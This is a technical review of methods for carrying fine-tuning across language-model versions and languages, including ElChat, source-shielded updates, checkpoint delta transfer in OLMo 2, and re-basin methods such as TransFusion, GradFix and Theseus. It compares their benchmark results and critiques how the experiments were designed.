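Training the chat model directly looks bad in the news experiment partly because Jindal and colleagues did not try to repair the model afterward. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a repair, called ElChat. One motive was that it also works for models with no public base model, such as Microsoft's Phi-4.

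The experiments covered Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, whose scripts the usual tokenizers split into very small pieces. Qwen 2.5 needs 3.48 times as many steps to process Amharic text with its original vocabulary as with the expanded one. Instruction data is also scarce, with only 472 Burmese examples in a large multilingual collection of hand-written instructions.

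ElChat has three steps:

1. Expand the vocabulary and train the chat model on raw text. A new tokenizer, built from text in the target language, supplies its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model lacks. Each gets a new row in the embedding and output matrices, and the row starts as the average of the rows for the old tokens that used to spell it. Training then runs on up to 250,000 documents without the chat template. It changes only the two vocabulary matrices, the two lowest layers and the two highest.
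2. Merge the trained model with the original chat model, layer by layer, leaving out the vocabulary matrices. The method is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of the straight line, though ordinary averaging gave similar results.
3. Copy the rows for the chat template's special tokens from the original model into the new one, in both vocabulary matrices.

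With ordinary averaging, the merge equals P + αE′, where α is between 0 and 1. This keeps the post-training at full strength and scales down the change made by the new text. Owodunni and Kumar similarly added a language change, scaled by 0.7, to a finished assistant.

The comparison between ElChat and the chat vector is narrow because the two models differ only in their four outer layers and vocabulary matrices. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and ElChat keeps the middle 28 exactly as Meta released them in the chat model. Yamaguchi and colleagues built the chat-vector model from a base trained in the same way, which also left the middle 28 layers unchanged. Adding the full delta to those layers makes them identical to the chat model's.

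### How ElChat compares with the chat vector

The table gives averages across languages for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores are percentages except for MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that another model grades from 1 to 5. IFEval is the strict score per prompt.

| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval (English) | GSM8K (English) | MGSM (Bengali, Telugu) | MT-Bench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | 38 | 33 | 27 | 3.04 |
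| ElChat | 47 | 58 | 46 | 2.92 |
| ElChat without merging | 34 | 40 | 37 | 2.53 |
| ElChat without copying | 39 | 37 | 32 | 2.65 |

ElChat scores higher than the chat vector on instruction following and much higher on mathematics, while the chat vector does slightly better in open-ended conversation. Three of the four tests are in English, so they mainly measure how well the model has kept its existing abilities rather than what it can do in its new language. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose English tests because few instruction tests exist in the new languages and because language models are unreliable judges of replies in those languages.

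MGSM is the exception, and its results depend on the model:

| MGSM | Qwen 2.5 7B, Bengali | Qwen 2.5 7B, Telugu | Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 23 | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| Chat vector | 60 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| Trained chat model, no repair | 39 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| ElChat | 46 | 35 | 51 | 41 |

In Bengali, the chat vector scores 14 points higher than ElChat on Qwen and 20 points lower on Llama. A model can get the right answer on this test despite misreading the question. In one Bengali problem, five of a gardener's flowers fail to grow, and ElChat reached the correct total by reasoning that he hadn't planted them.

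On four other target-language tests (summarisation, translation from English, reading comprehension and a multilingual MMLU), each method did better in half of the comparisons, the chat vector mostly with Qwen and ElChat mostly with Llama. With Llama, the chat-vector model did worse on both multiple-choice tests than the original chat model, which had no extra training in these languages. The best argument for ElChat in the target language is that it avoided such failures and improved on the original chat model in every one of these tests.

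In English, ElChat was ahead in eight of ten comparisons, but on Llama it still scored 7 points below the original chat model on MMLU and 18 points below it on translation into English.

Both methods kept the main benefit of vocabulary expansion, which is faster generation. They generated text in the new languages 2 to 6 times as fast as the original chat model, about the same speed-up as the adapted models had before any repair or delta was applied. When translating into English with Qwen, ElChat drew 95% of its output from the original vocabulary, while the chat-vector model and the other adapted models drew at most 71%. The added tokens all come from the new languages, so much of these other models' output was presumably not English.

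### Why the chat vector did worse here than in Chinese

Huang and colleagues had found that the chat vector worked better than training Llama 2 Chat on Chinese and that it preserved most of the model's English. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the contrast and suspect that simply adding weights is less robust than their own method. Differences in experimental design could explain the contrast more specifically.

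The two studies' results on direct training conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues compared the chat vector with a chat model that they had trained further and fine-tuned but never merged back with the original. Yamaguchi and colleagues' Llama chat model scored about 34 on IFEval before its repair, below the chat vector's 38. So in both studies, as in the news experiment, models given the chat vector followed instructions better than unrepaired chat models, and only the repaired chat model overtook them.

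The tests differ as well. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open-ended replies. The most similar test in the later study is MT-Bench, the only one on which the chat vector keeps its lead with Llama. A grader can still give a good score to an answer that is oddly formatted or runs on, but the checks in GSM8K and IFEval don't allow for either fault.

The template's special tokens probably explain much of the gap in mathematics. Without the copying step, ElChat scores 37 on GSM8K and 39 on IFEval, almost the same as the chat vector's 33 and 38. For GSM8K, Yamaguchi and colleagues present the worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation, so the prompt repeatedly uses turn markers that a base model barely learns. A model that handles these markers badly has trouble from the start. Anyone using a chat vector also has the official chat model and could easily copy the same rows from it.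 This is unlikely to close the whole gap, because ElChat also does badly without merging.

Vocabulary expansion creates another problem for the chat vector. During training, the 10,000 new rows and the outer layers adjust to the base model's middle layers, but adding the chat vector then replaces those layers with the chat model's. ElChat trains the new rows with the chat model's middle layers in place from the start.

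Huang and colleagues adapted their main model to Chinese with 3.1 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues used far less text, in languages that were probably much rarer than Chinese in the training data of Llama and Qwen. Adding a chat vector to a weaker adapted base gives a weaker chat model, though the shortage of text also affects ElChat.

### Freezing weights before training

A year later, much the same group argued for preventing the damage instead of repairing it. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) again train a chat model on raw text, but freeze half of most weight matrices before training begins.

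To choose what to freeze, the method runs 500 examples of English instruction data through the model. It scores each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the typical strength of the signal that reaches it. A column of a weight matrix holds all the weights attached to one input feature, so the method adds up the scores in each column and freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals. Everything else, including the vocabulary matrices, is trained as usual.

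The tests used OLMo 2 Instruct and 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. The scores below are averages for the 7B model. Translation is scored by its overlap with a reference translation.

| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | IFEval (English) | GSM8K (English) | Translation into target language | Reading in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5 | 79.6 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
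| All weights trained | 45.6 | 60.8 | 30.7 | 39.3 |
| Small adapters (AdaLoRA) | 66.9 | 72.1 | 19.9 | 31.8 |
| Random half of columns frozen | 60.8 | 68.3 | 30.2 | 39.4 |
| Source-shielded updates | 66.9 | 75.2 | 31.0 | 40.3 |

Training every weight lowered the strict IFEval score by 22 points. Llama 3 Instruct lost about 13 points on the same score in the largest news run, which used five times as much text. The models and training settings differ, but training on an unfamiliar language may well do more damage than training on English news. Small adapters avoided most of the damage because they learned almost nothing. Source-shielded updates learned as much as full training and lost less than a point on IFEval. The pattern was similar for the 13B model, which scored 76.3 on IFEval originally, 44.8 after full training and 73.0 with shielding.

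In tests on Igbo, freezing whole columns kept IFEval at 67.0, while freezing the same share of individual weights left it at 45.7, no better than the average for training all the weights. The choice of calibration data matters much less, since Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, worked as well as OLMo's own post-training data. This is useful because most developers don't publish theirs.

Shielding also reduced language mixing. Across the five languages, the shielded 7B models mixed languages in 1.0% of their replies to English prompts, compared with 6.4% and 16.9% for two competing methods. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked in English how to care for a wooden table, a model trained on Igbo with a competing freezing method replied in a mix of English and Igbo. Huang and colleagues had the opposite problem, with Chinese questions answered in English.

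A developer with very little text may not need to do much to protect instruction following. Training every weight on only 20 million tokens of Igbo still left IFEval at 64.5. GSM8K was more fragile, dropping by 11 points under full training and by about 1 with shielding.

Yamaguchi and colleagues say that repairs made after training, including the chat vector and their own ElChat, largely fail to prevent forgetting. But their main experiments compare shielding with other ways of training a chat model, and they treat merging as a separate strategy that one could combine with shielding. A fair comparison would train a shielded chat model and a base model on the same text, add the chat vector to the base model, and test both in the target language and in English. On the evidence so far, shielding is the most promising way to adapt a chat model directly, particularly when the model was released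 without a base.

### Putting the new text into chat form

Part of the damage in direct training comes from the form of the text. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) reports that ordinary continual pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi-4 breaks the chat template and leaves the models very poor at conversation. It instead extracts facts from the new documents and uses GPT-4o-mini to write them as instruction examples, so the chat model never trains on raw text. But this changes the original problem, since anyone who can get a capable model to write such examples no longer lacks instruction data. The method is also not an option for languages that the writing model handles badly.

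*IKnow* (2025) also learns from unlabelled text but presents the training task as an instruction and a response. This improved accuracy on question answering. The tests covered only that task and models of up to 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a larger assistant would keep its general behaviour.

The choice of starting point matters less to a developer who will redo post-training anyway. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on developing a multimodal model for science, compared base and instruct models as starting points in small-scale trials. After fine-tuning, the instruct model did about as well as the base model in one case and better in another. The base model's replies to mathematics prompts were slightly more varied at the start of reinforcement learning, with an entropy of 0.19 against 0.15 for the instruct model after continual pretraining. Variety helps because reinforcement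 learning compares different attempts at the same problem.

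## Controlled experiments on checkpoints of one training run

Comparisons between releases such as Llama 3 and 3.1 can't fully separate losses in the transfer from differences in the post-training recipe. Researchers can remove those differences by fine-tuning every base on the same data. Saved checkpoints from a single pretraining run work well for this because they have the same shape, tokenizer and starting point. Any gap between a model that received the transfer and one fine-tuned directly then comes from the transfer, apart from chance variation between fine-tuning runs.

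### Five checkpoints of OLMo 2

Lin and colleagues ran this experiment on five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, labelled C1 to C5 here. C1, C2 and C3 come from steps 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 of the web phase, which ends at C3. C4 and C5 come from steps 6,000 and 12,000 of the second phase, which has more mathematics and science data.

They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples from the Tülu 3 training data. Each run lasted 30,000 steps of eight examples, slightly more than one pass through the data. They then added each of the five deltas to the other four checkpoints, which gave 20 transferred models to compare with the five fine-tuned directly. The table shows GSM8K accuracy.

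| Delta added | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From C1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From C2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From C3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From C4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From C5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

If the same training changed every checkpoint's weights by nearly the same amount, as Lin and colleagues hypothesise, the transferred scores in each column would all be close to the bottom one. Only the transfers between C4 and C5 come near this. With C4's delta, C5 scores 77.1, 1.6 points above direct fine-tuning. The test has about 1,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of more than a point, and the result is best read as a tie. With C5's delta, C4 keeps 75% of the gain.

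The earlier checkpoints do much worse. Even with the best available delta, C1 gets 18% of the gain from direct fine-tuning, C2 gets 23% and C3 gets 43%. Lin and colleagues describe the same trend in raw points, with the shortfall from direct fine-tuning shrinking from 26.1 at C1 to 2.8 at C4. Raw points exaggerate the improvement, because direct fine-tuning adds 31 to 36 points to the early checkpoints and only 10 or 11 to the late ones.

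The most instructive case for a developer may be applying C3's delta to C4 or C5, where the new base is much better at mathematics than the one originally fine-tuned. The delta still helps, but it keeps only 37% of the gain on C4 and 48% on C5.

A delta can also do serious harm. Adding C1's delta to C5 cuts its score from 65.5 to 19.6. (A preprint of the paper gives 10.6 in its text but 19.6 in its table.) This is far below even the 45.1 that C1 scores after fine-tuning, so the two sets of changes must be interfering with each other. If C5 had only picked up the weaker model's behavior, its score would not have fallen so far.

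On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the late checkpoints behave the same way. C5 scores 34.2 with C4's delta and 33.0 after direct fine-tuning, and C4 scores 30.6 with C5's delta and 31.4 after direct fine-tuning. The early checkpoints fit the paper's account less well. Lin and colleagues say that C1, C2 and C3 form a mutually beneficial group. This is true on GSM8K, but on MATH500 every delta lowered the scores of C1 and C2, and only C3 gained. C1 had no gain to transfer, since even direct fine-tuning lowered its score from 14.6 to 13.4.

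This control narrows the experiment, which covers supervised fine-tuning on mathematics but not preference training or reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Capability or closeness

Lin and colleagues conclude from the table that a base has to reach a certain level of ability before it can use a transferred delta, and that transfer works best between models that are close in weight space, within a linearly connected region. Most of the table fits both conclusions, because the two most capable checkpoints, C4 and C5, are also next to each other in training. A few cells do more to distinguish the two conclusions.

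The base model's capability can't fully explain how well a delta transfers, since C5 has the highest score of any base and C1's delta sharply lowers it. Closeness can't fully explain it either, because the distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions but the transfer results differ. C2's delta adds 15.4 points to C3, while C3's adds only 5.6 to C2. C3's delta adds 4.1 points to C4, while C4's takes 1.8 away from C3. In six of the ten pairs, the later checkpoint gains more from the earlier one's delta than the earlier one gains from the later one's. The other four pairs match C1 or C2 with C4 or C5, where the later checkpoint's score had much further to fall.

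Transfer probably also depends on what the delta contains. C4 could already solve most GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, which added only the last 11 points. C3 lacks whatever the model learned in the second phase, and C4's delta probably doesn't supply it, because C4 had already learned it before fine-tuning.

The earlier test with OLMo's finished assistant supports this reading. The assistant's delta gave C3 the full gain in instruction following but left it far behind the assistant in mathematics. C3 is therefore close enough to the end of pretraining for a delta to work. C4's and C5's mathematics deltas seem to have failed on C3 more because it lacked mathematical ability than because it was too far from those checkpoints.

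It's harder to say why the early deltas damage the late checkpoints. C1's delta adds 7.2 points to C2 and 7.6 to C3, so another 329,000 steps of web training did not weaken it. But it takes 37 points off C4, which is only 6,000 steps after C3. If distance is responsible, those 6,000 steps must have changed the weights in a way that matters much more than the previous 329,000 did. Alternatively, the second phase's gains in mathematics may depend on small, recent changes that a delta from another checkpoint easily disrupts.

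Lin and colleagues didn't measure closeness separately from the transfer results. The derivation from linear connectivity in their appendix assumes that the two deltas are about equal, which is what needs explaining.

Another run could distinguish between the two explanations. Someone could train C3 for a further 12,000 steps on web text without the mathematics, then add C3's delta to this new base. The new base would be about as many steps from C3 as C5 is, but would lack C5's mathematical ability.

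### A chess skill moved along a training run

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, come close to such a test with much smaller models. They trained language models on chess games, with one token per move, and left every move made by a player in check out of the training loss, so the models read those moves but were not trained to predict them. At a chosen checkpoint, they put those moves back in the loss and continued training until the model put about 0.6 of its probability on legal moves when in check.

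They also trained a control from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps, without restoring the signal. Subtracting the control's weight change from the first model's removes the effect of ordinary extra training and leaves a delta for the one skill. They added this delta to the run's other checkpoints without further training.

For comparison, they taught some models a scrambled version of the skill, in which a fixed permutation relabels all the correct moves. A model starting from random weights needs almost the same amount of data to learn either version, but it learns nothing about the scrambled one from the rest of a chess game. The scores below are the probability a model assigns to correct moves under whichever rule the delta teaches.

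| Model size and rule | Delta taken at | At that checkpoint | At earlier checkpoints | At later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7M, true rule | 193M tokens | 0.59 | 0.54, then 0.45 | 0.61–0.62 |
| 9.7M, scrambled rule | 619M tokens | 0.61 | 0.41, 0.30, 0.16, 0.11 | – |
| 64M, true rule | 226M tokens | – | – | 0.58 at the next, then 0.63–0.65 |
| 64M, scrambled rule | 226M tokens | 0.62 | – | 0.37 at the next, 0.07 at the last |

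Without the delta, the later 9.7M checkpoints put only 0.33 to 0.37 of their probability on legal moves. In the 64M models, the delta was 1.5% of the size of the weights, and it still worked after the model had trained on more than eight times as many tokens. The delta raised prediction loss on other positions only slightly, by 0.04 to 0.05 nats at 9.7M and 0.01 to 0.02 at 64M.

When both deltas were transferred to later checkpoints of the same runs in the 64M models, only the one for the true rule still worked. So distance along a training run doesn't by itself make a delta fail, but it does when the delta teaches something the rest of the network doesn't support. However, the scrambled rule took longer to learn from these checkpoints, so its delta was probably larger, which may explain some of the difference.

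The earlier checkpoints gained less, and how much they gained depended on how ready they were to learn the skill. Marosi and Antal had measured how much data each checkpoint needed to learn the skill by ordinary training. In the two 9.7M runs, the rank correlations between that amount and the benefit from one transplanted delta were −0.95 and −0.77. This is good evidence for the capability explanation, provided that capability means readiness to learn the particular skill, which a benchmark score may not measure.

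Shared history still mattered, because the delta did not help checkpoints of a second run that differed only in its random starting weights, however far that run had progressed. The same happened with the two-weight network in the second section, where the delta was useless on a base with the same behaviour but a different history. A random change of comparable size did not help the original run either.

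None of the chess deltas for the true rule damaged a later checkpoint the way C1's delta damaged C5. The chess models trained on the same kind of data throughout, while OLMo's data changed between C3 and C4, which is where the early deltas began to do harm. The change of data is therefore a plausible cause, but the experiments also differ in model size and in the breadth of the skill. The larger chess model has 64 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as OLMo 2 7B, and the chess skill is a single rule.

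### A distillation delta on post-trained models

*Thinking at the Right Size* (Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by applying a delta from a base model to a post-trained model. The delta comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Zhou and colleagues made a 2.7-billion-parameter student from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by removing alternate layers but keeping the last one. They then trained the student on 1 billion tokens, half general text and half worked mathematics, to recover the performance lost with those layers.

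A developer who wants small versions of several assistants would normally repeat this for each one. Zhou and colleagues did it once, for the base model, and subtracted the student's initial weights from its trained weights. They added the difference to students cut in the same way from three post-trained Qwen3 models: an instruct model, a "thinking" model that writes out its reasoning, and one released as Qwen3 4B. They also ran the full distillation separately on each, so this study has the same fixed-recipe comparison as the OLMo one.

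The transferred students did about as well in mathematics as students that had their own distillation run. This held across a range of model sizes, which Zhou and colleagues produced by putting some of the teacher's layers back into the student. The two approaches were also close on IFEval and a corrected version of MMLU, though transferred models derived from thinking-style assistants scored slightly lower. Much of that gap came from formatting errors. The base student had never trained with the markers that enclose an assistant's reasoning, so the transferred models sometimes garbled them, and IFEval's scoring program evaluates only the text after the closing marker.

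Results for Olmo and Llama models were less consistent, with the transferred students usually falling between the separately distilled ones and a simpler baseline, which inserts the assistant's layers into the distilled base student without adding a delta. Zhou and colleagues say the method isn't uniformly reliable on these two families and suggest that its reliability depends on the details of post-training.

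They also measured the loss on general text along the straight line between a base model and its post-trained variant, which the OLMo study did not do. They found no sharp barrier, and the same was true of the corresponding students. They report similar results for the accuracy of generated answers. These measurements show that the targets in this study are closely related to the source, and the transfer mostly works, much as it does between C4 and C5. Closeness evidently helps, but the chess results suggest that it isn't always necessary.

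### Fine-tuning after the transfer

A developer who can do some training might fine-tune the transferred model further. The idea predates chat models. As Lin and colleagues describe it, *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2023) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one new domain after another, then reused the fine-tuning from an earlier version to help with a later one. One method used the old fine-tuned weights to initialize the new model, and the other trained the new model to match the old one's outputs. Both addressed classification tasks, and reuse improved accuracy and made training more efficient.

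Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all 20 of their transferred OLMo models on the same 220,000 examples for the same number of steps as before. GSM8K accuracy after this second round was as follows.

| Starting point | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| Base + C1's delta | – | 56.9 | 62.8 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Base + C2's delta | 50.1 | – | 62.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
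| Base + C3's delta | 48.5 | 57.6 | – | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| Base + C4's delta | 48.2 | 56.7 | 63.7 | – | 77.0 |
| Base + C5's delta | 47.6 | 55.6 | 63.5 | 74.6 | – |

In 19 of the 20 cases, fine-tuning a transferred model gave a higher score than fine-tuning the base alone. The advantage was largest at C2, where it was 5 to 7 points, and was mostly between 1 and 3 points at C4 and C5. Fine-tuning also repaired the damage from badly matched deltas, so Lin and colleagues conclude that choosing the right delta in advance is less necessary.

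Extra training is a simpler explanation for some of this advantage. A delta already contains the effect of one round of training on these 220,000 examples, so the models that start with a delta have had two rounds, while those in the top row have had one. A fair comparison would also give the plain base two rounds, but Lin and colleagues don't report such a run.

The C5 column is some reason to doubt that a good transfer gives the model a lasting head start. Before the second round, the four transferred models scored 17.3, 19.6, 70.3 and 77.1, and afterwards they scored 78.7, 78.6, 77.1 and 77.0, which reverses their order. The final differences are small enough to be chance, but if the head start lasted, one would expect the models with higher initial scores to finish ahead. Similarly, C3 finished best with the deltas from C4 and C5, neither of which had helped it before the extra training.

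On MATH500, only the early checkpoints benefited from a transferred start. C1, C2 and C3 finished 1 to 5 points higher with one. The four transferred starts averaged 31.5 at C4, compared with 31.4 for the base alone, and 32.4 at C5, compared with 33.0.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the second round harms performance on unfamiliar tasks. Their main evidence is GPQA Diamond, a version of the GPQA science test, on which the models scored 23% to 33% after the second round and 19% to 27% after plain fine-tuning. Guessing would get 25%, so most of these scores don't show whether a model kept its scientific knowledge or never had any. Two other tests, which appear only in the preprint, are more useful. With C4's delta and a second round, C5 scored 82.1 on a set of elementary word problems and 46.4 on problems about tables, compared with 81.8 and 48.5 after plain fine-tuning. These results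 are reassuring, but they cover only one pair of checkpoints and the tests are again in mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues tried the same thing with their transferred students, but further training did not improve the performance of the family of models built from them. The two results may not conflict, because the transferred students were already about as good at mathematics as the redone ones, and in the OLMo study a second round also did not improve the best transfer, C4's delta on C5.

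### Carrying a delta through several releases

If a developer releases a new base every few months, each fine-tuned model can supply the delta for the next. Lin and colleagues call this iterative recycling-then-finetuning and treat the five checkpoints as five releases. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the first base in the ordinary way.
2. Subtract that base's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get a delta.
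3. Add the delta to the next base and fine-tune the result.
4. Subtract the new base's weights from this latest model to get a new delta, and return to step 3 when another base arrives.

Each delta therefore carries the effects of all the fine-tuning so far. In the direct version, by contrast, the delta comes from a previous base that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The two versions are identical for C1 and C2, so the comparison starts at C3. The published paper and the preprint disagree about the iterative results on GSM8K:

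| Method | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| Direct reuse, then fine-tuning | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Iterative reuse, published paper | 63.4 | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| Iterative reuse, preprint | 67.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

In the preprint, iteration beats direct reuse at C3 by 4.3 points, which would be worthwhile. In the published version, that lead is 0.7 points, well within chance, and the largest lead is 1.6 points, at C5. The paper doesn't explain the change. In both versions, both kinds of reuse beat plain fine-tuning, but there is only weak evidence that iterating is better than using the last delta directly. C5 also reaches 78.6 with C1's delta and one further round, without the three releases in between.

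The difference in training rounds is an even bigger problem here. By C5, the iterative model has the effects of five rounds of training on the same examples, the direct model two and the plain model one. The experiment does show that errors don't build up as the delta passes from one base to the next, at least over five checkpoints with a full round of fine-tuning at each.

### How much compute this saves

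Lin and colleagues say that transferred models converge significantly faster during fine-tuning and reach a higher peak, and that the iterative version is faster still. They show this in training curves but don't report how many steps or GPU-hours were saved. The experiments themselves saved no compute because every model was trained for 30,000 steps, with or without a delta, so a developer would have to stop training early to save any.

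The transfer most clearly saves training at C5. Adding C4's delta gave a score of 77.1 with no fine-tuning, and another 30,000 steps left it at 77.0, so the transfer replaced the entire fine-tuning run. With C2's delta, C3 starts at 39.8, which is 20.6 points below what fine-tuning alone achieves. It therefore needs more training, and the amount saved depends on how quickly it closes that gap.

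## Tests where the new base is a distant relative

The successful transfers so far were between models with a common ancestor. But a developer may train a new release from random weights, as Meta did when it moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Weights in the same position then no longer do the same thing in both models, and a delta can even have the opposite effect, as in the two-weight example.

A new release may also be wider or deeper than the old one, or use a different tokenizer, so some of its weights have no counterpart in the old one.

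### Reordering the delta

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function a network computes. If W₁ holds the weights into the layer, W₂ holds the weights out of it and P is a matrix that reorders rows, then PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ together compute the same function as W₁ and W₂. Two separately trained networks may therefore have learned similar features in different orders. Re-basin searches for an order that aligns one network's neurons with the other's.

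An early method, Git Re-Basin, searches for the permutations that give the largest dot product between the two models' weights. Solving for all layers at once is intractable, so it solves one layer at a time and repeats until the permutations stop changing. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to Transformers with a method called TransFusion.

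The main difficulty is attention, where each layer has several heads that work separately. Reordering the layer as one big matrix can mix rows from different heads, and the layer then no longer computes the same function. TransFusion avoids this as follows:

1. Compare each head of the old model with each head of the new one, using the singular values of their query, key and value matrices. These don't depend on the order of rows or columns, so the comparison works before the heads' contents are lined up.
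2. Pair the heads so that the total difference is as small as possible.
3. Within each pair, reorder the rows to maximise the dot product.
4. Add a matching permutation to the connections that carry a layer's input around it, so that the two signals are in the same order when the network adds them.
5. Apply the resulting permutations, π, to the delta and add it to the new base: M = T + λπ(D).

The method needs no data, and one set of permutations works for any number of deltas from the same source base. Rinaldi and colleagues tested it on CLIP ViT-B/16, moving image-classification fine-tunes between two versions pretrained on different data. The last three columns give the change in accuracy relative to the new model alone.

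| Task | New model alone | Plain delta | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49.02 | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.97 | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.42 | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| DTD (textures) | 47.50 | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |

Reordering turned large losses into small gains. It also protected the model's other abilities. Adding the plain EuroSAT delta lowered accuracy on an unrelated image test by 16 points, while adding the reordered one barely lowered it. But the gains are tiny compared with those from fine-tuning. The source models scored above 95% on the first three tasks after fine-tuning. If the new model could reach the same scores with fine-tuning, TransFusion kept at most 11% of the gain on EuroSAT, 7% on SVHN and 2% on GTSRB.

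The language tests used CLIP's text encoders on four binary classification tasks, where TransFusion raised scores of 41% to 55% by 2.5 to 6.5 points. These tests are far removed from chat models, because the image network has about a hundredth as many parameters as an 8B model and only has to choose a label. Llama models would also need a different third step, because they encode word order by rotating particular pairs of query and key entries at different rates, so those entries can't be reordered freely.

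### Correcting the delta with a little data

Permutations can help only to the extent that each neuron has a counterpart in the other network. A few labelled examples of the task give a method more information. GradFix, the filter from *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, uses the gradient from each example to estimate which way each weight should move, and keeps only the delta entries that agree with the majority. If the majority is right for every weight, each remaining entry lowers the loss to first order, so adding a small enough multiple of the filtered delta must lower the loss.

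The table shows results averaged over five image tasks for another pair of CLIP ViT-B/16 models. The methods that need data use one labelled example per class.

| Method | Average accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| New model alone | 54.4 | 0% |
| Plain delta | 54.8 | 1% |
| TransFusion | 55.7 | 3% |
| Fine-tuning on the same few examples | 59.9 | 14% |
| GradFix | 64.5 | 25% |
| Delta filtered with the true signs | 85.7 | 78% |
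| Full fine-tuning | 94.7 | 100% |

The true signs come from a fully fine-tuned copy of the new model, so that row is an upper bound, not a usable method. With five examples per class, GradFix's lead over few-shot fine-tuning narrows from 4.6 to 2.6 points.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the old delta. In one variant, every entry takes its sign from the gradient vote, so the old delta contributes only the sizes of the changes. That variant scored 64.2, almost the same as GradFix. The gradient may account for most of the gain, and a control that gave every entry the same size would help settle this.

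GradFix also transferred fine-tuning from T5 v1.1, a small language model, to the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5. With 50 examples per class, it raised average accuracy on five sentence-pair tasks from 43.5% to 58.5%, while full fine-tuning reached 89.4%. Plain addition and few-shot fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy. The unmodified FLAN-T5 scored near chance on all five, so part of the improvement may be learning which labels to output. A chat version of GradFix could take its gradients from a few prompts with good replies, but these experiments cover only classification.

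For models of different widths, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, introduced Theseus. It runs the same small set of unlabelled inputs through both models and records what enters and leaves each layer. It then finds the rotations R_in and R_out that best turn the old model's signals into the new model's, and converts each layer's delta with

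D′ = R_out D R_inᵀ

Read from right to left, this expression translates the new model's input into the old model's coordinates, applies the old change and translates the result back. In a transfer from CLIP ViT-B/16 to a wider version, Theseus used two batches of data and raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 58.8 to 66.6. Full fine-tuning raised it to 90.4, so Theseus achieved 25% of that gain. Padding the delta to fit the larger matrices gave no gain. Theseus assumes that the models have the same number of layers, so a transfer between different depths needs a separate method to match the layers.

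### Training adapters to survive an update

A developer who expects a new release can also prepare for it while fine-tuning the old one. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, did this for small adapter modules such as LoRA. They studied releases they describe as further pretraining of the previous version, including Qwen 2 to 2.5 and InternLM 2 to 2.5. These versions are more closely related than models trained from separate random initializations, but ordinary adapters still transferred poorly between them.

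Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the old and new versions on the same mathematics data and compared their internal signals. The attention layers behaved much alike in the two versions, while the feed-forward layers differed. Their method, Trans-PEFT, therefore disturbs the feed-forward layers at random while the adapter trains on the old base:

- **Masking** sets some of the numbers inside a feed-forward layer to zero.
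- **Dropping** removes a feed-forward layer's whole output for one pass. A 20% chance of dropping worked best.

An adapter trained this way can't rely too heavily on any one feed-forward neuron or layer, so it should depend more on the attention patterns that survive the update. The results for LoRA at 7B were as follows.

| Update | Adapter and base | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
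| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Ordinary, old base | 81.0 | 44.1 | 62.8 | 68.5 |
| | Ordinary, moved to new base | 40.0 | 32.1 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| | Trans-PEFT, moved to new base | 84.6 | 47.7 | 79.3 | 74.1 |
| | Retrained on new base | 84.9 | 49.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| InternLM 2 → 2.5 | Ordinary, old base | 74.4 | 28.9 | 47.6 | 62.4 |
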